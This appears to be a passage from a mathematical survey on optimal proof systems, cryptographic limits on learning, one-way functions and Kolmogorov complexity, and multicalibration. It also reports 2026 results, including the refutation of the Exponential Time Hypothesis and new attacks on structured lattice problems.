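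Krajíček and Pudlák use related statements about consistency. They show that a p-optimal system exists exactly when there is a finite list T of true arithmetical axioms such that, for every consistent finite list of axioms S, an algorithm running in time polynomial in n can construct a proof from T that no proof from S of length at most n reaches a contradiction. Such a T would fulfil a finite version of David Hilbert's hope of proving mathematics consistent from one fixed set of axioms, and they conjecture that none exists.

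### What existence or non-existence would imply

E is the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)). NE is the class in which "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in that time, and coNE is the same for "no" answers. Krajíček and Pudlák show that tautologies have an optimal proof system if NE = coNE and a p-optimal one if E = NE.

We can see why NE = coNE is enough by looking again at the claim that g outputs only tautologies on strings of length n. For a fixed g, we need only about log n bits to write this claim down. If it is false, it has a certificate of polynomial length in n, consisting of a string and an assignment that makes g's output on that string false. That length is exponential in the length of the claim, so deciding whether such claims are true is a coNE problem. If NE = coNE, true claims also have certificates of polynomial length in n, and we can attach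 them to g's proofs. Johannes Köbler, Jochen Messner and Jacobo Torán later showed that the same equalities for doubly exponential time are enough.

Proving that tautologies have no optimal proof system would therefore prove NE ≠ coNE. It would also prove NP ≠ coNP, which is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

An optimal proof system would also give complete problems for several *promise classes*. In one such class, UP, the promise is that every "yes" instance has exactly one certificate. Bounded halting, which is complete for NP, has no obvious counterpart for UP, because a checking program might accept two certificates for the same input, and we can't generally tell from its code whether it does. A p-optimal system for tautologies would provide proofs that programs satisfy this promise. Egidy (2026) lists many similar results in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to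 Optimal Proof Systems*.

Chen and Flum, in *On p-Optimal Proof Systems and Logics for PTIME*, found an equivalent question in logic. Researchers have long looked for a logic whose sentences express exactly the properties of finite networks that polynomial-time algorithms can decide. One difficulty is that an algorithm reads a network's points in some order, while the property must not depend on that order. In one proposed logic, sentences may mention an ordering, but a sentence counts as true of a network only if its truth value is the same under every ordering, both for that network and for every other network up to the same size. Chen and Flum prove that we can check each sentence of this logic in polynomial time exactly when tautologies have a p-optimal proof system. Most experts doubt that such a system exists. Some other logic could still express exactly the polynomial-time properties,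 and there is no comparable reason to think that impossible.

Some problems provably have no best algorithm. Chen and Flum give Larry Stockmeyer's example, the set of programs that don't accept their own code within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the code. Any program B that accepts exactly this set must accept its own code, since rejecting it would put B in the set. It must also take more than 2ⁿ steps to do so. The same is true of copies of B padded with useless instructions. Another program can recognise these copies and accept them quickly, so B isn't optimal.

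Messner similarly proved that no problem that is at least as hard as every problem in coNE has an optimal proof system. Every nonempty problem in NP has one, but nobody has found one for any problem outside NP.

### Evidence from oracles

Egidy and Glaßer (2024), in *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find*, constructed an oracle for which the polynomial hierarchy is infinite when all algorithms can use it. With this oracle, no problem in PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory) has an optimal proof system unless it is in NP. With another of their oracles, no problem outside nondeterministic quasi-polynomial time has one. So no proof that works with every oracle can show that such problems have optimal proof systems, which helps explain why these systems are hard to find.

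Egidy has since constructed an oracle with the opposite effect, under which every PSPACE problem has a p-optimal system and the hierarchy is still infinite. Together with an older oracle by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay, these constructions cover all four combinations:

| Polynomial hierarchy | Every PSPACE problem has an optimal system | No PSPACE problem outside NP has one |
|---|---|---|
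| Collapses | Baker, Gill and Solovay | Egidy |
| Is infinite | Egidy | Egidy and Glaßer |

Therefore, a proof that works with every oracle can't settle the question by assuming that the hierarchy is infinite, as most complexity theorists expect. According to Egidy and Glaßer, no widely believed assumption about complexity classes is known to settle it either way.

Even if no proof system is optimal, there may be no algorithm for improving every proof system. A *recursive jump operator* is an algorithm that takes any proof system and returns one that the original can't simulate. If such an operator exists, there is no optimal system, and Erfan Khaniki asked whether the converse is true for tautologies. Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, constructed an oracle under which there is neither an optimal system nor a recursive jump operator. The main idea is that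 each possible operator J fails on a proof system that runs J on its own code and then simulates the system J returns. Egidy also shows that the problems Messner proved to have no optimal system do have recursive jump operators.

### One bit of advice

Cook and Jan Krajíček found that an optimal proof system exists if it can use one bit of advice for each proof length. The bit indicates whether a particular function outputs only tautologies on strings of a given length.

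To let one bit do this, we number all possible proof systems and give each combination of system and length its own proof length. For example, we could represent system a and length n by the number (a + n)(a + n + 1)/2 + n. System 3 and length 10 then give 91 + 10 = 101. To use a 10-bit proof from system 3, we pad it to 101 bits. The optimal system works out from the length 101 that it should consult system 3, and reads the advice bit. If the bit is 1, it runs system 3 on the first 10 bits and outputs the result. If the bit is 0, it outputs some fixed tautology. (The padding must also be long enough to cover system 3's running time.)

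Olaf Beyersdorff, Köbler and Sebastian Müller extended the method to every set whose members a program can list, including those for which Messner ruled out optimal systems that use no advice.

This doesn't give an optimal *algorithm* with one bit of advice. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) points out that a universal search for proofs has to try many proof lengths, each with its own advice bit, so it needs a polynomial number of bits in total.

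Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5.1 also uses advice to avoid a difficult choice among programs. Their advice specifies the program with the lowest error, while Cook and Krajíček's certifies that a program makes no errors.

### Accepting a few false theorems

We can do without advice if we allow some errors. In *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity*, Hirsch and Itsykson (2009) consider randomised algorithms that eventually accept every theorem but may accept some non-theorems. They assume that we can efficiently generate random non-theorems of each length. For tautologies, for example, we could choose a truth assignment and write a random formula that is false under that assignment.

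The algorithm gets a statement x and a number d that controls the error rate. Fewer than one in d of the random non-theorems may have a probability above 1/4 of being accepted. The algorithm can take any amount of time to accept a theorem.

Hirsch and Itsykson prove that one such algorithm is optimal. On every theorem, its median running time is at most polynomially longer than that of any other, provided we hold the other algorithm to a somewhat stricter error limit. It works as follows:

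1. Run several programs on x in parallel.
2. When a program accepts x after T steps, generate random non-theorems and run the program repeatedly on each, for at most T steps.
3. If it accepts too many of them too often, ignore it. Otherwise, accept x.

A sample can't prove that a program meets the error limit exactly, so the method needs a margin. Running many copies of a valid program and accepting if at least 3/8 of them do makes its errors much rarer, so if the limit for bad non-theorems is 1%, we can assume that a valid program has at most 0.25%. The test rejects a program when at least 0.5% of the sample looks bad. With enough samples, the test almost always accepts the valid program and rejects one that exceeds 1%.

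The result is asymptotic, like Levin's. The number of programs in step 1 grows with the iterated logarithm of the input length, so the algorithm tries only five programs even on an input of 2^65,536 bits.

We still don't know whether optimal *proof systems* exist when we allow such errors. Hirsch and Itsykson show that any such system with an efficient method of finding proofs gives an algorithm of the kind they study, but they leave the converse open.

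### Running time, proof length and squared error

Hirsch and Itsykson's algorithm and Kosoy and Appel's estimator for samplable problems both test programs on random examples whose answers we already know, so we don't have to prove anything about the programs. But the two methods optimise different things.

| Method | What it optimises | Permitted loss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | Running time on each input | Constant factor | Answers that are easy to check |
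| Barak's algorithm | Worst running time at each input size | Polynomial | An instance checker |
| Cook and Krajíček's proof system | Proof length | Polynomial | One bit of advice for each proof length |
| Hirsch and Itsykson's algorithm | Median running time on each theorem | Polynomial | Random non-theorems |
| Kosoy and Appel's estimator | Mean squared error in polynomial time | An amount that vanishes on average | Random solved examples, or logarithmic advice |

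The first four methods have no time limit, while an estimator has to produce an output by a deadline. We could turn universal search into an estimator by stopping it at the deadline and outputting one half if it hasn't finished. But this would ignore partial evidence, such as the last digit of the number on the licence plate, which changes the odds without settling the question.

There is no useful partial evidence for a hard-core bit. Given f(x) for a one-to-one one-way function f, universal search can look for x and check each candidate by applying f. It finds x as fast as any program can, up to a constant factor, and x determines the bit. But because f is one-way, the search will almost never finish within polynomial time, whereas the optimal estimator immediately outputs one half.

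## Which patterns does cryptography put beyond efficient prediction?

A hard-core bit is an unpredictable answer to a single question. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed that a whole function can be just as unpredictable, so that even an observer who has seen many of its values can't guess the next one.

A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions f_s, one for each k-bit seed s. Anyone who knows s can compute f_s(x) quickly. But if s is random and secret, no efficient algorithm that can request the values of f_s at any points it chooses can tell them from the values of a truly random function with more than negligible advantage.

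Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali build such a family from a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Write G₀(s) for the left half of G(s) and G₁(s) for the right half. The bits of x then say which half to keep at each step:

$$f_s(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)=G_{x_n}\left(\cdots G_{x_2}\left(G_{x_1}(s)\right)\cdots\right)$$

To compute f_s(011), we keep the left half of G(s), run G on that and keep the right half, then run G on the result and keep the right half again. For 128-bit inputs, a full table of values would have about 3 × 10³⁸ entries, but computing any single entry takes only 128 runs of G.

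The proof that this works replaces outputs of G with truly random strings, one level of the tree at a time. An algorithm that makes q queries reaches at most q places on each of the n levels, so at most qn replacements affect it. If the algorithm had an overall advantage of ε, at least one of these replacements would give it an advantage of at least ε/(qn), and the algorithm could be used to break G.

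It follows that no efficient learner can predict f_s. Suppose a learner could query f_s at points of its choice and then predict the first bit of f_s(x) for a new random x correctly 51% of the time. We could run the same learner on an unknown function and check its prediction against the true value at x. If the function were truly random, the prediction would be right half the time, so the learner's success rate would distinguish f_s from a random function. In the 1984 paper that introduced PAC learning, Leslie Valiant concluded from this that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that small circuits compute.

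### Formulas, automata and threshold circuits

Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that, if RSA is secure, even several classes of functions much simpler than small circuits cannot be learned efficiently. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A learner can make its own solved examples by encrypting random messages. If it could learn from these to decrypt new ciphertexts, the encryption would be insecure.

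Decryption also has to be simple enough to belong to the class in question. RSA decryption raises the ciphertext to a secret power and takes the remainder on division by a public number N. If N = 33, the public exponent is 7 and the secret exponent is 3, the message 4 encrypts to 16, because 4⁷ leaves remainder 16. Kearns and Valiant include the ciphertext and its repeated squares, reduced to their remainders, in the input given to the learner. Here those numbers are 16, 25 and 31. Since the secret exponent is 3 = 1 + 2, decryption multiplies only the first two, and 16 × 25 = 400 leaves remainder 4, the original message.

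Once the squaring is done, the remaining steps are to multiply some numbers from a list and take a remainder. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this, and so can a threshold circuit of constant depth, which is a simple kind of neural network. The label to predict is whether the message is odd, and guessing it noticeably better than a coin flip is as hard as inverting RSA.

If RSA is hard to invert, no efficient algorithm that learns from random examples can reliably predict the outputs of formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits better than a coin flip. The same holds if *Blum integers* (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4) are hard to factor. The learner's predictor can be any efficient program, whereas earlier hardness results often depended on restricting its form.

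Finite automata, which read their input once from left to right with a fixed set of states, are equally hard to predict. An automaton can't evaluate a large formula in one pass over a string, but one with polynomially many states can if the example repeats the string many times.

Automata are no longer hard to learn when the learner can ask about strings of its choice and check its guesses. Dana Angluin gave an efficient algorithm in 1987 that learns any automaton this way. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later proved that choosing the examples doesn't help with formulas, under the same assumptions about RSA and factoring.

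The results for random examples also depend on the distribution. Kearns and Valiant's examples are ciphertexts with their repeated squares, which look nothing like uniformly random strings. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan showed how to learn constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates from uniformly random inputs in quasi-polynomial time. Kharitonov showed that no method can be much faster if factoring is hard enough. Under Kosoy and Appel's special error class, quasi-polynomial time is also the point at which a problem starts to count as fully known.

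### Lattices and noisy equations

RSA and factoring are easy for a large quantum computer, so later work looked for other assumptions. Oded Regev introduced *learning with errors* (LWE) in 2005. The secret is a list s of n numbers, and each example is a random list a together with

$$b=\left(a_1s_1+a_2s_2+\cdots+a_ns_n+e\right)\bmod q$$

where e is a small random error. With s = (3, 5), q = 17 and a = (2, 7), the sum is 41, which leaves remainder 7, and an error of 1 makes b = 8. Without the errors, we could find s by solving about n equations. With them, the usual method fails, because combining equations also combines their errors until nothing is left of the signal.

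Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. If those lattice problems are hard in the worst case, then for suitable q the pairs (a, b) look completely random, and given a, no efficient learner can predict b noticeably better than chance. This is about as simple as an unpredictable pattern could be, because the function to learn is linear apart from the noise.

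Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov applied Regev's encryption schemes to *halfspaces* in 2006. A halfspace outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A single halfspace is easy to learn from correctly labelled examples by linear programming. They considered intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, which output "yes" only when every halfspace does. They proved that an efficient learner for these intersections could be used to efficiently find the shortest vector in any lattice where that vector is shorter, by a factor of about n^1.5, than every vector that isn't a multiple of it. The proof works because Regev's decryption rule mostly checks whether a remainder is close to zero.

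Stefan Tiegel (2023) showed that even one halfspace becomes hard to learn if a few labels are wrong. Assuming that standard lattice problems are sufficiently hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can produce a predictor noticeably better than a coin flip, even when some halfspace correctly labels all but a vanishing share of the examples. Kosoy and Appel's search through short programs succeeds in this setting, called agnostic learning, but a halfspace in n dimensions takes far more than log n bits to write down.

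### Predictors that exist but can't be found

Nearly all of these patterns have a short predictor. A program that contains the seed, the RSA exponent or the weights of the halfspaces predicts every case correctly, or as accurately as the noise allows. For a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit seed, this program is only slightly longer than the generator's code.

Solved examples are even enough to identify it. A function that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has a chance of at most 0.99^10,000 of agreeing with 10,000 random examples. The chance that any of the 2¹²⁸ possible seeds gives such a function is therefore at most

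$$2^{128}\times0.99^{10{,}000}\approx0.000008$$

Any seed that fits the examples will almost certainly predict well. The learner has all the information it needs to find one, but no fast way to do so.

Other patterns have no short predictor at all. The hard-core bits of a one-way function are an example if the function permutes the strings of each length and is hard to invert even with polynomially long advice.

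RSA can provide an example of each, depending on when someone chooses the key. If every question comes with a new public key, no efficient program does noticeably better than chance. If there is one key for each size, a program with the secret exponent built in is always right, but nobody can find that program from the examples.

An optimal estimator can predict a pattern well only if some short program can, where "short" means a fixed program plus about log k bits of advice. Kosoy and Appel's search can find such a program if it exists, because it tries every program of up to log j bits on solved examples. The search can reach a 128-bit seed only with a budget near 2¹²⁸.

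One half can be an optimal estimate even when a longer program makes no mistakes. If we fix one seed s of k bits for each size k, then for nearly every choice of seeds, no efficient algorithm with a logarithmic amount of advice can predict the first bit of f_s(x) with a Brier score noticeably below 1/4. There are only polynomially many advice strings at each size. If one of them helped for more than a negligible share of the seeds, we could distinguish f_s from a random function by picking an advice string at random and testing it on examples. With k bits of advice, the advice can be the seed, so the best score drops to 0.

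The difficulty of finding predictors limits how far Theorem 5.2 can be extended. If solved examples come from an outside source whose workings are hidden from the estimator, the search still matches every rival with logarithmic advice. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient method of learning from examples can match every rival with k bits of advice, because one of those rivals has the seed as its advice.

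### Prediction without one-way functions

If one-way functions don't exist, long predictors can be found after all, at least on average. Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton gave the basic argument in 1993. Suppose a learner sees m random examples of a function f_s with a random secret s, and consider the map

$$(s,x_1,\ldots,x_m)\;\mapsto\;\left(x_1,f_s(x_1),\ldots,x_m,f_s(x_m)\right)$$

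This map is easy to compute. If no function is one-way, some efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs, finding a seed that fits the examples. By the calculation above, a 128-bit seed that fits 10,000 examples predicts well. Blum and colleagues use the same result to build cryptography from any learning problem that is hard on average.

Their method needs a function with fixed answers. Universal extrapolation, from Impagliazzo and Levin's 1990 paper, also handles random sequences, by finding random bits that could have produced the data so far. It is "universal" because it doesn't require knowing which program produces the data. The predictor can treat the data as the output of a randomly chosen program, with each l-bit program weighted by 2^(−l), run for a fixed polynomial number of steps. This mixture is easy to sample, so the predictor can extrapolate from it.

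The cost of not knowing the program is small. If the true program has l bits, the mixture gives each sequence at least 2^(−l) times its true probability. Let p_t be the true probability that bit t is 1, given the earlier bits, and m_t the mixture's probability. A standard inequality between logarithmic and squared error then gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[(m_t-p_t)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{l\ln2}{2}$$

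For l = 100, the right-hand side is about 35. Over a million bits, the mixture's average Brier score is therefore at most 0.000035 above the best possible score for someone who knows the program. An actual extrapolator only approximates the mixture, which adds a small error. Trying all 100-bit programs would take about 10³⁰ runs, whereas the extrapolator needs only polynomial time.

Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum (2006) studied a source that changes as it is observed. In their example, Alice and Bob share a secret that lets Alice recognise Bob. Eve listens to them and tries to impersonate Bob. They proved that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob exactly when one-way functions don't exist. They assume that Eve knows how the secret was drawn and how Bob uses it.

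Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima removed that requirement in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023) and also obtained agnostic learners. Their work implies that several kinds of average-case learning are either all possible or all impossible. These include agnostic learning from an unknown distribution and the seemingly much easier task of beating a coin flip on uniformly random inputs with chosen examples. If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom functions rule out even the second task, and if they don't exist, both tasks are possible.

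All these learners work on average over secrets that some efficient process could have drawn. They may fail on a secret that an adversary picks after seeing the learner, and the basic theorem guarantees success only at infinitely many input sizes.

### The shortest fast program

In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass connected all this to a single question about random strings. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it quickly:

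$$K^t(x)=\min\left\{|p| : p\text{ prints }x\text{ within }t(|x|)\text{ steps}\right\}$$

Here t is a fixed polynomial. By the theorem, one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings.

This hardness gives a one-way function, whose input is a number l and an l-bit program and whose output is l together with what the program prints in t steps. Anyone who could invert it could find K^t(x) by trying l = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter returned a program that prints x. An inverter that works on typical outputs also works on typical strings, again by Levin's domination condition. Every n-bit string has a program that simply contains it and is only a constant number of bits longer, so a random program prints any given string at least about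 as often as coin flips would, apart from a polynomial factor.

The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have short, fast programs, and random strings almost never do, so computing K^t would distinguish the outputs from random strings. But if the generator stretches its seed a lot, its outputs are so rare that an algorithm could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about most strings. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed, which makes its outputs common enough that errors on them would noticeably raise the algorithm's overall error rate.

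Later work extended the connection. Hirahara (2023) defined a version of time-bounded complexity for distributions, and proved that one-way functions exist exactly when both NP is hard in the worst case and approximating this complexity is NP-hard under randomised reductions. A proof that the approximation is NP-hard would therefore rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland. Marshall Ball, Liu, Noam Mazor and Pass found a similar characterisation of public-key agreement, based on two programs that produce a conversation together.

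### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

No one has proved any of the hardness assumptions in this section, and a well-known assumption of a related kind turned out to be false in October 2026. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). A strong version, SETH, says that as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows, the time needed gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ, the time it takes to try every assignment.

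As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves the problem for any fixed number of variables per condition. With m conditions, it takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

This refutes both hypotheses. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH, using a deterministic algorithm that counts the solutions as well. Both results have proofs in Lean. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler argument that appeared a month later.

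The improvement over 2ⁿ appears very slowly. With a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent is exactly n when n = 65,536 and still about 0.66n when n = 2¹⁰⁰. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

Many results had the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard". They are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard. Computational Complexity lists several:

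- Finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time in n (from ETH).
- Finding a group of k mutual friends can't be done much faster than by trying all of the roughly n^k groups (from ETH).
- Among n lists of 0s and 1s, each somewhat longer than log n, finding two that never have a 1 in the same place takes about n² steps (from SETH).

Each of these claims could still be true for some other reason. The same applies to the average-case hardness that Chen, Hirahara and Vafa derived from ETH. The learning results above didn't assume ETH, so they keep their support.

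P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim than ETH. It requires only that 3-SAT have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithm's running time, 2^(n log log n/√log n), grows far faster than any polynomial. The algorithm also has few consequences for NP as a whole, because translating a problem such as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the result is slower than existing methods. Fortnow notes that getting subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), and the OpenAI algorithm is far slower than that.

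The same reasoning applies to one-way functions. To invert f, we can write "f(x) = y" as a 3-SAT problem with about one variable for each step in the computation of f. If f takes about k steps on k-bit inputs, the new algorithm inverts it in time 2^(o(k)), which for very large k is faster than trying all 2^k inputs. So functions that take so few steps to compute can't be *exponentially* hard to invert. If f takes k² steps, the new algorithm is slower than trying every input. The algorithm doesn't invert f in polynomial time in either case.

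Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that no polynomial-size circuit made of additions and multiplications computes the *permanent* of a matrix, a sum much like the determinant but without the minus signs. People had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But the result covers only algebraic circuits and concerns worst-case inputs, so it doesn't provide a one-way function.

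### Attacks on particular one-way functions

The refutation of ETH doesn't threaten one-way functions in general, but it has led to new attacks on specific ones. According to *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Kiltz, posted a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives similar attacks on versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure, using a compact encoding of the equations to limit growth in the number of variables. ChatGPT wrote the derivation with Smart's prompting, and Smart presents it for mathematicians to check, not as a practical attack.

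In *structured* LWE, the random lists come from multiplying polynomials, which makes encryption much more efficient. In late November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that two structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the constants make the algorithm impractical.

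The algorithm is impractical at the sizes that standard schemes use. For a fixed number of polynomials of size n, its running time is n^(O(log n)). When n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use n = 256. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) points out that standard schemes use fixed sizes of at most 1,024, while the algorithm has an advantage only at extremely large sizes.

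The learning results of Klivans and Sherstov and of Tiegel use lattices without this structure. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use such unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n + o(n) Samples*, gives a classical algorithm that solves unstructured LWE in subexponential time, 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)), in two cases. In the first, q is polynomial in n and the errors grow more slowly than any power of n. In the second, the errors are polynomial and q is quasi-polynomial. Neither case covers Regev's original encryption scheme, where both the errors and q are polynomial. A bounded observer would still need a polynomial-time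 algorithm to predict these patterns, and Hu's takes nearly exponential time.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet. According to the statement, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. This most recent news is harder to assess because the companies name no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

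We therefore can't tell whether RSA or factoring is affected. Even if one of them is, a weakness can be serious for keys of a particular length without providing a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, and Kearns and Valiant's results would then stand. A polynomial-time method for factoring would remove the support for those results, since it would also break RSA. Pseudorandom functions would still exist if some other function is one-way. Levin has described a specific function that is one-way if any function is, so constructing pseudorandom functions doesn't depend on picking the right candidate.

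## How else can a bounded estimate be judged?

Kosoy and Appel compare an estimator with every polynomial-time rival, so their guarantees hold only in the limit. Researchers in complexity theory and algorithmic fairness instead fix a class of tests in advance and get guarantees with explicit numbers. Other researchers judge an estimate by the arguments behind it, which could work even for a question with no solved examples.

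### Repairing a predictor

Let P(x) be our estimate of the answer f(x), both between 0 and 1. A test S gives each question a weight between −1 and 1, and looks for weights under which P is too high or too low on average. P passes a class of tests with tolerance ε if, for every S in the class,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x)\right]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that such a P exists for every f, however hard f is to compute, and that P need only be somewhat more complex than the tests. This is the *complexity-theoretic regularity lemma*. Their simplest proof, adapted from work on graphs by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan, repairs a predictor until it passes:

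1. Start with P(x) = 0 for every x.
2. Look for a test S, or the negative of one, with E[(f − P)S] > ε.
3. If there is one, replace P with P + εS and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each repair lowers the mean squared error by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε², by the same calculation that turns a trader's profit into a better rival in Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 2.1. The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² repairs. For ε = 0.05, that is 400. (Starting from P = 1/2 cuts this to 100, because the initial error is then at most 1/4.)

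A repair can push P outside the range from 0 to 1. Moving such outputs back to the nearest end of the range after each repair never increases the error, so the limit of 1/ε² still holds. Trevisan and colleagues instead cut off the running total of the corrections, which requires a longer proof and up to 8/ε² steps.

The tolerance matters a lot for rare answers. Suppose we give every number near 7614829 a 6.3% chance of being prime, and the only test selects numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. These are 4/15 of all numbers, and about 23.7% of them are prime, so the correlation is 4/15 × (0.237 − 0.063) ≈ 0.046. The predictor passes with a tolerance of ε = 0.05, but with ε = 0.01 it needs 14 repairs, which raise the estimate for the selected numbers to about 20%.

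An estimator can pass the tests without being right often. If no test can distinguish the answers from fair coin flips, the constant estimate 1/2 passes. Trevisan and colleagues explain that P may make many mistakes, but that the tests can't separate the inputs where it is wrong from those where it is right.

### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

About a decade later, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues arrived at the same condition in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They wanted predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan, to be fair to many overlapping groups at once. Each test picks out a group, and a predictor that is right on average for every group is called *multiaccurate*.

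Averages can hide large errors. Suppose a lender gives half of a group a 20% chance of repaying and the other half an 80% chance, when half the people in each part will repay. The predictions are right on average for the group, but they are misleading for everyone in it. *Multicalibration* rules this out by applying the condition separately to each value v that the predictor outputs:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x)\mid P(x)=v\right]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

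In the example, the error is 30 percentage points for the people with a prediction of 20%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibrated predictors also exist for every f and are only slightly more complex than the groups, if we ignore values that P outputs very rarely.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, restate these conditions as a game like those in cryptography. A test A sees a question x and an outcome y, which is 0 or 1. The outcome is either the real one or a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability P(x). P succeeds if A accepts about equally often in both cases. The difference between its acceptance rates is

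$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-P(x))\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\right]$$

so A is really checking a correlation, with A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) as the weight. If A sees only x and y, this is multiaccuracy. If it also sees P(x), it is multicalibration. In two stricter versions, A can ask for P's predictions on other inputs or read P's code. Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for all four, and prove lower bounds on how complex the predictors for the stricter versions must be.

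Multicalibration also reveals structure in hard problems. In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) describe it as a way to divide the questions into about 1/ε pieces, using a circuit not much more complex than the tests. Within each piece that isn't too small, the tests can't distinguish the answers from flips of a coin with one fixed bias. Each such piece therefore resembles one of Garrabrant's irreducible patterns, although the tests may be too weak to identify which questions belong to it. If 10% of the answers in a piece are "yes", the piece contains a hard-core set with about 20% of its questions, even if f as a whole is easy for larger circuits.

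The name "regularity" comes from Endre Szemerédi's theorem that any large, dense network can be divided into a limited number of parts with random-looking links between them. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) shows that, for networks, multiaccuracy corresponds to Frieze and Kannan's weaker version of this theorem, and a strict form of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's original.

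### One prediction for many decisions

Kosoy and Appel judge estimates by squared error, but people use estimates for decisions in which errors are penalized differently. Someone offered 10-to-1 odds that a number is prime should accept if the probability that it is prime is above 1/11. Someone whose penalty equals the absolute error should answer 1 if the probability is above one half and 0 if it is below.

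An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that serves all such purposes. For each cost function, we choose the action that would be best if P(x) were the true probability. The result must be nearly as good as that of the best rule for that cost function in some fixed class. Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021). They showed that a suitably multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for every convex cost function that doesn't change too abruptly (as summarised in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, 2023).

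A later argument is short and covers any bounded cost. Let ℓ(a, y) be the cost, between 0 and 1, of action a when the outcome is y. If we replace the real outcomes with coin flips drawn from P, the expected cost of a rule that takes action a(x) changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P(x)-f(x))\,\left(\ell(a(x),1)-\ell(a(x),0)\right)\right]$$

Suppose that, for both our rule and a rival, the average loss with real outcomes differs by at most ε from the average loss with outcomes drawn from P. Our rule has the lowest possible average loss when outcomes are drawn from P, so its average loss with real outcomes is at most 2ε higher than the rival's.

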